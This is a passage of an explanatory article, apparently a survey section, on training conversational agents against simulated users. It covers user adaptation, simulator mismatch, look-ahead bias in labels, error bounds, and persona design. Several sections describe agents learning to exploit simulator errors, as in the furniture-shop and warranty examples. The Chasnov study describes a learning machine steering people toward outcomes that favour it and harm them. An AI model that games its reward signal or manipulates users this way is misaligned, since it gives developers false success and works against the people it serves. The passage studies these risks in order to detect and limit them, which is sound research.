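Carroll and colleagues also ran an experiment in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to a serving counter, which earns 20 points. The experiment used five kitchen layouts, including some where the cooks easily collide and others where they do best by passing things to each other.

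For each layout, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, split them into two sets, and trained a small network to imitate the players in each set. They used one imitator as the frozen partner for training an agent and the other as a held-out partner for testing. For comparison, they also trained agents without human data, some with copies of themselves (self-play) and others within a small population of agents. Both methods are joint training, since the partners were learning too.

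Sixty people then played all five layouts, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the frozen imitator scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play just missed significance with all games included (p = .06), but was significant after the researchers removed games in which people made no attempt to cooperate (p = .01). So training with a frozen partner fitted to a few human games worked at least as well as training with partners that learned but had never seen a person play.

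The same experiment shows a drawback of freezing the simulator. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In the most cramped kitchen, they kept carrying the soup to the counter by one route, even when a person was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved. The agent trained with the imitator never had a partner that adapted to it, and Carroll and colleagues write that it "cannot learn and take advantage of human adaptivity". They suspect that human adaptation also explains why this agent's lead over the self-play agents was smaller with people than with the held-out imitator, which could not learn to step aside.

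If they are right, tests against frozen held-out simulators overestimate the harm from agent habits that people can learn to work around, and underestimate the harm from habits that people can learn to exploit.

A language model is better placed to adapt than the imitators were, because they chose each move from the current state of the kitchen, with no record of the agent's earlier moves. A language model that could read the whole game so far might detect the agent's route and move out of the way, but it would have to detect the route again in the next game.

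### What a wrong model of learning costs

A simulated user that learns in the wrong way can be worse than one that doesn't learn. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), 60 people cleared a table with a robot arm three times in a row. The score was the number of objects that ended up in the bins. The robot could stay idle, pick up the closest bottle, or pick up both bottles.

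If the robot stayed idle, it earned 2 points per round, because the person cleared two cups. Picking up the closest bottle earned 3 points if the person had moved a bin out of the way. Otherwise, the robot knocked a bin off the table and earned only 1. Picking up both bottles earned 4 points if the person had also emptied the heavy bottle of water, and 0 if not. People knew none of this at the start, so the robot had to let them see it fail.

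The researchers compared two ways of planning the robot's actions. One assumed that after any failure a person has a 90% chance of understanding all of the robot's limits (complete adaptation). The other assumed a 90% chance of understanding only the action that had just failed (partial adaptation). People working with the partial-adaptation robot scored 42% more over the three rounds. The difference was 52% when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next time and told the robot's program whether they had learned.

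The complete-adaptation robot began with the closest bottle, since that failure carries a smaller penalty, and then went for both. But six of the ten people in the main version of that condition had not guessed from the first failure that they needed to empty the other bottle. The paper's payoffs can also be used to work out how a third robot, which assumes people never learn, would do. The table shows the expected totals if people actually learn only about the action they have just seen.

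| The robot's assumption about people | What it does in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| They learn everything from one failure | Closest bottle, both, both | 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6 |
| They never learn | Idle, idle, idle | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| They learn only about the action they saw | Both, both, both | 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56 |

The never-learn assumption, which is built into a frozen simulator without memory, beats the over-optimistic one. The experiment didn't include such a robot, and the gap might have been smaller with real people, because a few emptied the bottle without having seen the need. In simulations with many random tasks, the advantage of the correct model shrank with more rounds, since everyone learned in the end.

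### Habits that wear out, and users who lose

The advice-timing model in *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) shows how users can come to ignore an assistant that gives unneeded advice. A simulated person makes a series of decisions, and the assistant either gives advice or stays silent each time. Without advice, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always right, but the person follows it with a probability called engagement. Each piece of unneeded advice multiplies engagement by 0.7, so five in a row cut it from 1 to 0.17. Useful advice raises it again.

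In a demonstration with 100 decisions, the situation switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. The person was right 85% of the time when the assistant always gave advice and 77% when it never did. A policy that took future engagement into account raised the person's accuracy to 91% by staying silent in familiar situations.

A simulator without memory would keep the person's engagement fixed at 1. Constant advice and advice given only in unfamiliar situations would then both score 100%, so training would not favor the second policy, although it is better once people can lose interest.

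The size of the effect is uncertain. In further simulations where the situation changed at random, the advantage over constant advice was 3 percentage points (86.6% against 83.6%). It disappeared when the simulated person was right only 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, because advice was then useful in every situation. Steyvers and Mayer did not test their engagement rule on people.

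Users' adaptation can reward an agent's bad habits instead of punishing them, so a developer can't always leave the correction to the market. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) found such a case in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. People used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their input and on a number the machine chose, which they couldn't see. The machine was learning at the same time, but to minimize a different quantity. The three experiments had 20 people each and differed only in how the machine learned.

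In two of them, the outcome moved in the person's favor as the machine adapted faster or learned to predict the person's responses. In the third, the machine tried slightly different rules for responding to the person and moved toward whichever gave it a better result. Over repeated trials, this led people to the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for them, even though they were responding optimally to whatever rule it was using.

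Reinforcement learning on live conversations similarly varies the agent's behavior and reinforces whatever earns reward. The game was far simpler than a conversation, with one number per player. Still, a developer who rewards something users don't want, such as time spent or extra purchases, can't rely on users to correct the agent by adapting. A simulator fitted to people's behavior at the start of the third experiment would not have shown how they behaved by the end.

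### How much people change in practice

The best measurements come from image generators, where researchers can give an old prompt to a new model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of DALL-E, without telling them which, and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2, and their pictures came closer to the target. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. The new model alone accounted for 51% of the improvement, and the rest came from people writing differently. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no benefit on DALL-E 2, so what people had learned was specific to the model they had used.

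Lin made the same kind of swap with everyday use of Midjourney, before and after version 4 replaced version 3 in late 2022. People asked less often for "realistic" or "detailed" pictures, which version 4 produced anyway. They used more color and photography terms and wrote prompts closer to ordinary sentences. Lin attributes 73% of the change in the pictures to changed prompts, 20% to the new model and 7% to the combination of the two. These percentages measure how much the pictures changed, not how much they improved, and some of the change may come from people wanting different pictures.

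If conversations work similarly, a developer who upgrades an agent and tests it with simulated users fitted to the old agent's logs could miss about half of the improvement.

The evidence is weaker for chat assistants. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used its assistant Claude for longer attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. According to The Decoder, experienced users succeed about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers on the same task. Claude itself judged success from the transcripts. Some of that difference may be due to selection, because people who got poor results are more likely to have stopped using Claude.

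Users of different products also change in different directions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot narrowed their range of purposes and subjects by roughly 10% to 30% over time, while the less active users in WildChat, the collection that Suh and colleagues used, broadened theirs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined the donated chat histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. Their topics became more varied, and by mid-2025 most of them had revealed personal data to ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself changed several times in those years, so the histories don't show how much of the change came from users adapting to it. Developers have no general rule for how users change that would suit every simulator.

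### Simulators with memory

Several recent simulators carry information from one session to the next, but it is seldom about how the agent behaves. In *Momento* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with the same user over several sessions, the simulated user's replies depend on earlier sessions. The user can return to an unfinished task or change a preference. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), which generates long series of conversations for testing agents' memories, gives the simulated user a summary of the facts established so far. This keeps the user's story consistent, but a user can remember mentioning a nut allergy without having learned that the agent gives way when pressed.

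The recommender study *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) comes closer to user adaptation. Each simulated user has a preference profile, a detailed memory of recent rounds and a longer-term memory. In every round the user picks one item from the recommender's list, and the choice depends on what earlier lists contained. The recommender can therefore lead simulated users to develop new tastes, although they only choose items and don't converse. In *EAU* (2026), a separate model instead revises the simulated user's rules and persona instructions as the agent changes.

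A simulator with a memory is still frozen, as is one whose persona changes between conversations. The hard part is getting the learning rule g right. A developer can write any speed of learning into it, and the table-clearing experiment shows the harm of getting it wrong. To fit g to real behavior, the developer needs logs that follow the same people from their first session with an agent through their later ones. A long memory also gives the simulator more unfamiliar histories, meaning conversations so far that are unlike those it was fitted to. Refitting to newer logs would include people who have met the agent, but they would then have to adapt to the retrained agent.

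### When adaptation matters

This effort is worthwhile only for some agents. A developer can decide by considering how often users return, how much is at stake for them, and how visible the agent's habits are.

Repeat use is easy to measure from logs as the share of conversations from people who have used the agent before. If that share is a few percent, regulars hardly affect the average. The exception is when users talk to one another, as students in one course or readers of a bargain-hunting forum might, because they can learn from each other's sessions.

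A user has reason to study an agent if behaving differently could get them a refund, a discount or a better grade. Small annoyances that would be harmless once also matter if they recur. Five needless warnings a day, for example, are a reason to switch the assistant off.

You can check for visible habits by giving someone ten transcripts and asking them to predict what the agent will do at certain points in an eleventh. If they can, customers will be able to as well. A habit can also matter when people see only its results, as they did in Chasnov and colleagues' game.

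When all three are present, the developer should expect users to adapt. With an agent that renews passports, the stakes are high and the agent's behavior is predictable, but most people use it once in several years, so a frozen simulator without memory is enough. An agent that handles refunds for a large shop has regular customers, money at stake and a policy that people can work out by trial and error. The developer can still train it with a frozen simulator, but one-off tests are not enough.

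Such an agent needs a test in which the same people return for several sessions over days or weeks. One group should use the trained agent and another the agent from before reinforcement learning, because people also get better at the task itself. The developer then compares how each group's results change between the first session and the last. The developer should also count people who stop coming back, since leaving is one way of adapting to the agent.

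## When the agent leaves the conversations the simulator was built on

Freezing the simulator has a drawback even if people never change. A simulator fitted to logs has learned how people answered the agents in those logs. The agent in training differs from those agents, usually increasingly as training goes on, and creates conversations unlike the logged ones. The simulator then has to reply without data on what a person would say.

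Suppose a furniture shop fits a simulator to the logs of an old agent that sent an order summary only after a customer had decided to buy. In those logs, nearly everyone who received a summary replied "yes, go ahead". Early in training, random sampling leads the new agent to send a summary to a customer who has only asked about delivery times. The simulator still replies "yes, go ahead", where most real customers would say they were only asking. That conversation scores 1 and the others in its group score 0, so the update makes early summaries more likely. Soon the agent sends a summary in its first message, which is even further from anything in the logs.

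The agent's success rate can rise with the simulator but not with people, even if the simulator's errors don't favor the agent on average. Suppose the agent tries ten unfamiliar tactics that would each succeed with 50% of real customers. The simulator overrates five of them by 20 points and underrates the other five by 20, so its average error is zero. Training moves the agent toward the overrated five. Its success rate rises to 70% with the simulator but stays at 50% with people. Testing the simulator on held-out logs would not reveal the problem, because those logs come from the same earlier agents as the logs it was built on.

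Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the agent changes during training. But training can still work when the agent's conversations differ from those in the simulator's data. Their human-fitted simulator produced the better agent even though its data came from chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are larger models than that agent.

### How errors add up over a conversation

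An early error can affect every later turn, because each reply becomes part of the conversation history. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) claim in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that the resulting mismatch "compounds quadratically over turns". Their theorem compares the expected reward a fixed agent gets with real users (J_real) to what it gets with the simulator (J_sim).

Let δₜ be the simulator's error at exchange t. To compute it, take the histories that this agent and real people reach, add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of every possible next message, and average over the histories. The result lies between 0 (identical) and 2 (no overlap). If the reward at each exchange is at most R_max in size, then over T exchanges:

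|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × ( T·δ₁ + (T−1)·δ₂ + … + 1·δ_T )

The proof compares two versions of the conversation, one with people and one with the simulator, that start out the same. At exchange t, the simulator adds at most δₜ to the difference between them. Passing both versions through the same agent and the same simulator can't increase the difference already there. After t exchanges, the difference is therefore at most δ₁ + … + δₜ, and the expected reward at that exchange differs by at most R_max times this sum. In the total over T exchanges, δ₁ is counted T times, δ₂ is counted T−1 times, and so on. If every δₜ equals δ, the expected total reward differs by at most R_max × δ × T(T+1)/2, which is 15δ for five exchanges and 55δ for ten when R_max is 1.

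This is a very loose upper limit, and actual errors can partly cancel out. People and simulators rarely choose exactly the same words, so δ is probably close to 2 for any current simulator, which puts the limit above the largest difference the rewards allow. The theorem also assumes a fixed agent, so it doesn't describe how δ grows as training moves the agent away from the logs.

The quadratic growth also assumes a reward at every exchange. With a single reward at the end, the same argument gives R_max × (δ₁ + … + δ_T), which grows linearly with the conversation's length if the errors stay the same size. Most of the training described so far uses a single final reward, as does the experiment by Wang, Yuan and colleagues. Growth could still be quadratic if the simulator's error increased steadily during a conversation, as it might when the history becomes less and less like the conversations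 the simulator was built on.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to tutor a student in mathematics and to help a user edit a document. No people took part. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user in conversations with the untrained agent, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter simulator on the user turns. They call this step calibration. For comparison, they trained one agent against the same 7-billion-parameter model, prompted but not fine-tuned, and another on logged histories without a simulator. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests. The document score measures word overlap with a reference text.

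| Training | Mathematics, % correct | Document score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Logged histories only | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training against the prompted simulator left the agent worse at editing than when it started, and its output grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens per conversation. Calibrating the simulator prevented both. In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators was within the variation among the three repeats. The same large model supplied the calibration data and played the test user, so the experiment shows the benefit of matching the simulator to the user the agent will meet, but not that the method reproduces how people behave. It also doesn't test quadratic growth, since the researchers didn't compare conversations of different lengths.

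### A test with a deliberately bad agent

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) provides human data on unfamiliar agents, with 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes using one of two recommenders. The good one tried to help, while the bad one was told to subtly misread requests, ask about side issues and insert fun facts. The researchers also degraded the bad one's product search. People reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad recommender (a rate of 0.16 against 0.06).

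The researchers fitted simulators only to conversations with the good recommender, then had them shop with the bad one and compared their behavior with that of people who had used it. One simulator was a fine-tuned model, another retrieved the three most similar human conversations at every turn to use as examples, and a third had only a prompt. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and human behavior, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The last column shows a fine-tuned simulator that was also trained on conversations with the bad recommender.

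| Behavior with the bad recommender | Prompt only | Looked-up examples, good recommender only | Fine-tuned, good recommender only | Fine-tuned, both recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
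| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.108 |

On the full set of 11 measures, the fine-tuned simulator that had never seen the bad recommender was closer to people than the prompted one on 9. It was also at least as close as the simulator fitted to both recommenders on 10. Chance may explain some of that, but there is no sign that data from the bad recommender helped. (The paper's text says that looking up examples generalized better than fine-tuning on 8 of the 11 measures, but its own figures show the reverse.)

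So a simulator fitted to human turns can cope with an agent unlike those in its data, at least in short shopping conversations. The simulated conversations were still far from human. Two random groups of people using the good recommender differed by only 0.033 in number of turns, and a trained classifier could tell the simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than this one, because an agent in training is rewarded for finding messages that the simulator misjudges, whereas the bad recommender was unhelpful only in ways the researchers chose in advance. Meshi and colleagues did not train an agent against their simulators and left that to future work.

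### Labels that depend on the old agent

Developers often want to choose what kind of user the simulator plays, such as one who is easily frustrated. A common method is to have a language model label each logged conversation after reading all of it, then fine-tune the simulator to produce the user's messages given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator trained this way depends on the agent in the logged conversations.

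The paper treats the problem as one of cause and effect. What a user says next can depend on the conversation so far, but not on what the agent will do later. A label written after the conversation also reflects the agent's later behavior. If the old agent gave useless answers, "easily frustrated" may describe the agent's effect on the user rather than the user's character. A simulator that receives this label at the start uses information from the future, which the paper calls look-ahead bias.

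In their example, an agent recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the poor one 20%. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "buys". A new agent always recommends the good item and would sell to 80% of real customers. But the simulator picks the label "buys" half the time and acts it out whatever the agent recommends, so the new agent appears to sell to only 50%.

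For a whole conversation τ, with P_old for probabilities under the old agent, the distortion is:

P_sim(τ) / P(τ) = E[ ∏ₜ P_old(z | Hₜ) / P_old(z | Hₜ, yₜ) ]

The average is over the labels z that the annotator might give τ. Each factor is the label's probability before the agent's reply yₜ divided by its probability after the reply. For a sale of the good item, the single factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which lowers the true 80% to 50%. If the label describes something settled before the conversation, such as the customer's budget, the agent's reply doesn't change its probability and every factor is 1.

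A second theorem gives a lower bound on the variance of the weights that would correct the simulated conversations, like w in the covariance formula for the gap. If the mismatch between the old and new agents has a variance of at least η at every turn, the variance of the weights over T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. With η = 0.125, the value in one of the paper's examples, the bound is 0.80 after five turns and 2.25 after ten.

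To test this, the researchers collected human conversations with thirteen footwear-shopping agents, each with its own system prompt. They fitted simulators to the conversations with nine of the agents and tested them on the other four, which included a dry technical expert and an "Efficient Matchmaker" limited to 40 words per reply. Some simulators received a fixed label based on the whole conversation. Others wrote a short note before each message on the user's mood, mental effort and intent, based only on the conversation so far. Half of each kind were also agent-aware, meaning they could read the agent's system prompt.

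The paper's error ratio measures whether simulated users vary as much as people do in how much they write. The researchers counted the words the user wrote in each conversation, then divided the variance of that count among simulated conversations by the variance among human conversations of the same length. A ratio of 1 means the two variances are equal.

| Simulator | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more |
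|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 1.76 | 2.36 | 3.52 | 4.89 | 7.19 |
| Fixed label, agent-aware | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
| Step by step | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Step by step, agent-aware | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

In the longest group, the variance ratio of 7.19 corresponds to standard deviations of about 186 words for the simulator and 70 for people. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.18 to 16.27, and for conversations of two to four turns the fixed-label intervals include 1. The columns compare separate conversations of different lengths, so they don't show whether errors grow within a conversation.

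The fixed-label simulator's average behavior also differed from people's. It wrote 25.4 words per turn to the Efficient Matchmaker, while people wrote 11.7 and the step-by-step, agent-aware simulator wrote 11.8. When the researchers gave a simulator the label "ends frustrated", 75% to 78% of its conversations ended in frustration, whichever of the four agents it talked to, compared with 8% to 13% for people. An agent trained against such a user would learn that nothing it does can prevent frustration. A "low patience" profile set before the conversation worked better. It led to frustration 38.6% of the time with the dry expert but 9.8% with an agent that responded to the user's feelings.

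Most of the improvement in the table came from dropping the fixed label, since the step-by-step simulator did well even without seeing the agent's prompt. A simulator without labels avoids look-ahead bias altogether, but developers then can't choose the type of user. Goals can introduce the same bias. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarize each user's goal from the logged conversation, and the summary may include wishes the user formed only after reading the old agent's suggestions.

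### Telling the simulator which agent it faces

An agent-aware simulator has one more input, a description d of the agent:

xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | c, d, Hₜ, yₜ ; φ)

The developer fits the simulator on conversations with many agents, each paired with a description d, so that it learns how users' behavior varies with the agent. When the agent changes, the developer changes d and leaves the simulator's weights φ unchanged. The description also helps the simulator interpret a fixed label, because "ends frustrated" implies a more irritable user if the agent was patient than if it was rude.

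This has a limit in reinforcement learning, which changes the agent's weights but usually not its system prompt. The simulator would receive the same description at step 600 as at step 1, even if the agent's behavior had changed. For agents whose prompts are hidden, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest summarizing their observed behavior in a short "policy card". A developer could rewrite such a card from recent transcripts every 50 steps or so. But the paper tested simulators only for evaluating agents with different prompts, not for training one, and a card might well leave out the odd phrase that an agent has learned to exploit.

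The simulator also has to extrapolate when an agent's description is unlike any it was fitted to. For example, a simulator fitted to nine shopping assistants has little basis for predicting how people would respond to a debt collector. The description should cover the agent's manner but leave out its private instructions, because real customers can't read the system prompt. If the prompt authorizes a £20 discount, an agent-aware simulator that sees it might ask for the discount before the agent mentions it.

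### Warning signs to log during training

While the agent trains, developers can watch for conversation histories that are unfamiliar to the simulator. The signs below are inferred from how the problem arises, and no experiment described here has tested whether they work as warnings. It is therefore best to record each one before training and track changes in it alongside the agent's scores with held-out partners.

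**Perplexity on human replies to similar histories** measures how well the simulator predicts people in the kind of conversation the agent now produces. A perplexity of 20 means that the simulator is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Every 50 steps, the developer can sample the agent's current conversations, find the most similar histories in human logs that the simulator wasn't fitted to, and compute the simulator's perplexity on what the people said next. Failure to find close matches is itself a warning, and it also makes the perplexity mean little. The method requires access to the simulator's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

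**Disagreement among simulators** can be measured even where there are no human replies. The developer fits perhaps five simulators, using different base models or different parts of the logs, and gives them all the same histories from the current agent. The developer then compares how often they accept, object or leave, ignoring differences in phrasing. If their acceptance rates ranged from 40% to 50% before training and now range from 20% to 90%, at least one must be far from the rate for real users. Agreement is weaker evidence that the simulators are accurate, since simulators fitted to similar logs can make the same mistake.

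Conversation lengths outside the human range are the easiest sign to log. In the footwear data, people averaged 3.1 to 3.6 turns with each of the thirteen agents, so an average of seven in training would be suspicious. But a normal length is only weak evidence that the conversations are realistic. In a test on WildChat, Tennenholtz and colleagues found that a prompted simulator with a fixed label averaged 8.6 turns, while people averaged 4.3. Telling the simulator to keep to a length limit lowered its average to 4.5, but it still made highly detailed requests in 38% of conversations, compared with 11.5% for people.

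### Short rollouts from real conversations

One way to limit the damage is to keep the simulated part of each conversation short. The developer cuts off a logged human conversation and has the agent and simulator continue it for one or two exchanges before scoring the result. The conversation before the cut is real, so the simulator responds to a history that contains only one or two messages from the new agent. Suh and colleagues list these short rollouts among the possible remedies, along with simulators that estimate their own uncertainty and refitting on new data. Short rollouts come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent practices in a learned model of its environment.

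The theorem on compounding errors shows the possible benefit of simulating fewer exchanges. With a reward at every exchange and R_max equal to 1, the limit is 55δ for ten simulated exchanges and 3δ for two. With a single final reward, it falls from 10δ to 2δ.

But the old agent wrote the agent's messages before the cut, so the new agent gets less practice at handling the consequences of its own earlier messages. The mathematics results from Wang, Yuan and colleagues suggest how much this can reduce performance in the extreme case, where the agent trains only on logged histories. That training reached 85.0%, compared with 89.3% and 91.5% with full simulated conversations.

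Short rollouts are also harder to score. A booking may need six more exchanges when the rollout ends, and a judge that estimates whether it will succeed gives the agent one more thing to exploit. If the developer cuts some logged conversations near the end and starts rollouts there, the usual outcome check works, provided any database records are restored to their state at the cut. The simulator also needs the user's goal, if possible one set before the conversation, because a summary of the whole log would bring back look-ahead bias.

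A sensible compromise is to mix short rollouts with full conversations. The developer can start with rollouts of two simulated exchanges and lengthen them as long as the warning signs stay near their starting values. If the signs worsen at four exchanges, the developer can return to two while collecting human replies to the conversation histories where they worsened.

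## Getting more from a simulator that stays frozen

Short rollouts limit how far a frozen simulator's mistakes can spread. A developer can also improve the simulator before freezing it. Changing how it samples replies takes the fewest resources, changing the instructions in its prompt takes more, and training a new simulator on human conversations takes the most.

### Simulator collapse

Language models trained as assistants tend to give the same few answers to the same prompt, which is known as mode collapse. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why agents trained with a single simulator do badly with people and with unseen simulators. In what they call simulator collapse, the simulator nearly always reacts in its most common way, and the agent learns a narrow strategy that exploits that reaction.

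A small calculation shows how this can happen. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it to write replies that people rate highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let p₀(x) be the pretrained model's probability of reply x, r(x) the reply's rating and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of this training is:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

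Raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. If that preference adds α · log p₀(x) to the rating, and the replies are otherwise equally good, then:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β)

The exponent is above 1, so common replies become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose half of the customers offered a warranty care most about its price, 30% about what it covers and 20% about the paperwork. If a pretrained model has learned these proportions and is sharpened with an exponent of 3, it plays the three types of customer 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

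Now suppose the agent has to choose its pitch before it knows which customer it has. A discount pitch persuades 90% of price-minded customers and 20% of the others, while a pitch that covers all three concerns persuades 70% of both groups. With real customers, the discount pitch succeeds 55% of the time and the broader pitch 70%. With the simulator, the discount pitch succeeds 75% of the time, so the agent learns to use it even though it does worse with real customers.

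### Sampling whole messages instead of tokens

The simplest countermeasure is a higher sampling temperature, and Zeng and colleagues' agent held up better after training at 1.0 than at 0.1. At temperature T, the model draws each token with probability proportional to p^(1/T), so values above 1 flatten the distribution again. But this affects every token, including the digits of an order number, so a high temperature also garbles details.

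Verbalized sampling, which Yu and colleagues apply to the simulator, adds variety at the level of whole messages. It works like this:

1. The program shows the simulator its goal and the conversation so far, and asks for several possible next messages, say five, with a probability for each.
2. The program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one message at random in those proportions.
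3. The agent sees only that message, and its reply starts the next round.

A model asked for one message tends to write the most typical one, whereas asking for a list with probabilities makes it describe a range of customers, including less common ones. If the list restored the 50%, 30% and 20% split from the warranty example, the broader pitch would also win in training. The simulator stays frozen because this procedure doesn't change during training.

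Yu and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks: τ²-bench; Persuasion for Good, where the agent asks a partner to donate to charity; and CooperBench, where partners write software together. Verbalized sampling improved success with held-out partners by up to 9% over training with one ordinary simulator. Training the agent jointly with a population of simulators that also learn improved success by up to 14%. Both figures are best cases and may come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't measure what unfreezing the simulators adds. A human study showed a similar gain with real users, and both methods kept the agent's strategies more varied.

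The main drawback is the extra text. A run with 3.84 million simulator requests, the maximum for *UserRL*, would produce 19.2 million candidate messages and discard four-fifths of them. The stated probabilities are only the model's guesses, so a developer with logs should compare how often simulated and real customers accept, object or leave. Because the program draws each message separately, a customer could be furious in one message and cheerful in the next. Choosing a persona at the start of the conversation helps prevent this.

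Sampling can only bring out behavior that the model already has. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* found that text from different language models fell within one narrow, predictable region, while human replies varied much more. Replacing one frozen model with several may therefore add less variety than the number of models suggests. A larger model may not help either, since neither simulator size in *Not Every User Says It All* gave a stable advantage.

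### Personas and difficult customers

A simulator can be varied and still too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people and language models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and three groups of people each covered all 165 tasks. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. In a task about returning an air purifier, a person gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o finished in three. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators.

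An obvious approach is to prompt the simulator to act as a more difficult customer. The researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, then compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks. Most rows of the table give the percentage of user messages with each feature, but the second row gives the percentage of the user's words that came in the first two messages.

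| Feature | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Long dashes | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changing strategy | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as instructed. But it expressed twice as much uncertainty as people did, and it showed less emotion than before, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test covered only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might work. A developer should still measure a persona's effect before training an agent with it.

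In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) automated that process of writing and measuring. Their method evolves a short program that writes personas for any task in a domain. It starts with four traits (terseness, skepticism, frustration and ambiguity). For each task, the program assigns combinations of traits to up to ten customers and writes instructions for each, leaving the customer's goal unchanged. The simulated customers then talk to an agent, and a language model edits the program based on the scores and examples of good and bad conversations.

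The score has two parts, both computed from 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back. For human-likeness, a classifier trained on real and simulated conversations estimates the probability that each new one is human. Coverage compares the group of simulated customers with the whole set of real ones:

coverage = 1 − (A + B) / 2D, or 0 if that is negative

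A is the average distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, B is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one, and D is the average distance between two human conversations. Ten copies of one real customer would make B zero, but A would stay large because most real customers would have no close match. Coverage also discourages odd behavior that fools the classifier, because those conversations would be far from any human one and increase B.

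In blind tests, annotators took the evolved customers for humans 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the standard simulators. Agents fine-tuned on conversations with these customers also had 23% higher task success than the default baselines in live conversations with people. The personas take less work than a new simulator, but fitting them still requires human data. For the two customer-service domains, Chopra and colleagues used the 495 human conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

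Making simulated users more difficult doesn't help by itself. In *Not Every User Says It All*, the agent trained on damaged messages handled them no better than the one trained on intact messages. Difficulty is useful only when the agent can learn to deal with it. For example, a simulated customer who withholds an order number can teach the agent to ask for it only if the customer provides it when asked.

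### A simulator built from human conversations

A lot of work can go into a simulator before it is frozen. Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters and trained it in three stages.

**Predicting human messages.** The researchers trained an existing language model on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations to write the user's next message. This took 32 GPUs nearly five days. Models trained without this stage soon got worse at many tasks during the later reinforcement learning.

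**Learning the reasons behind messages.** The simulator then learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The agent never sees the simulator's thoughts.

**Practicing difficult behavior.** The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once. One of them taught 13 behaviors that GPT-5.6 had identified in the same 2,155 conversations.

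| Aspect of the conversation | Behaviors |
|---|---|
| Information the user gives | Judges answers by an unstated standard; refuses or only partly answers clarifying questions; leaves something out and then blames the assistant; relies on a false premise; contradicts an earlier statement |
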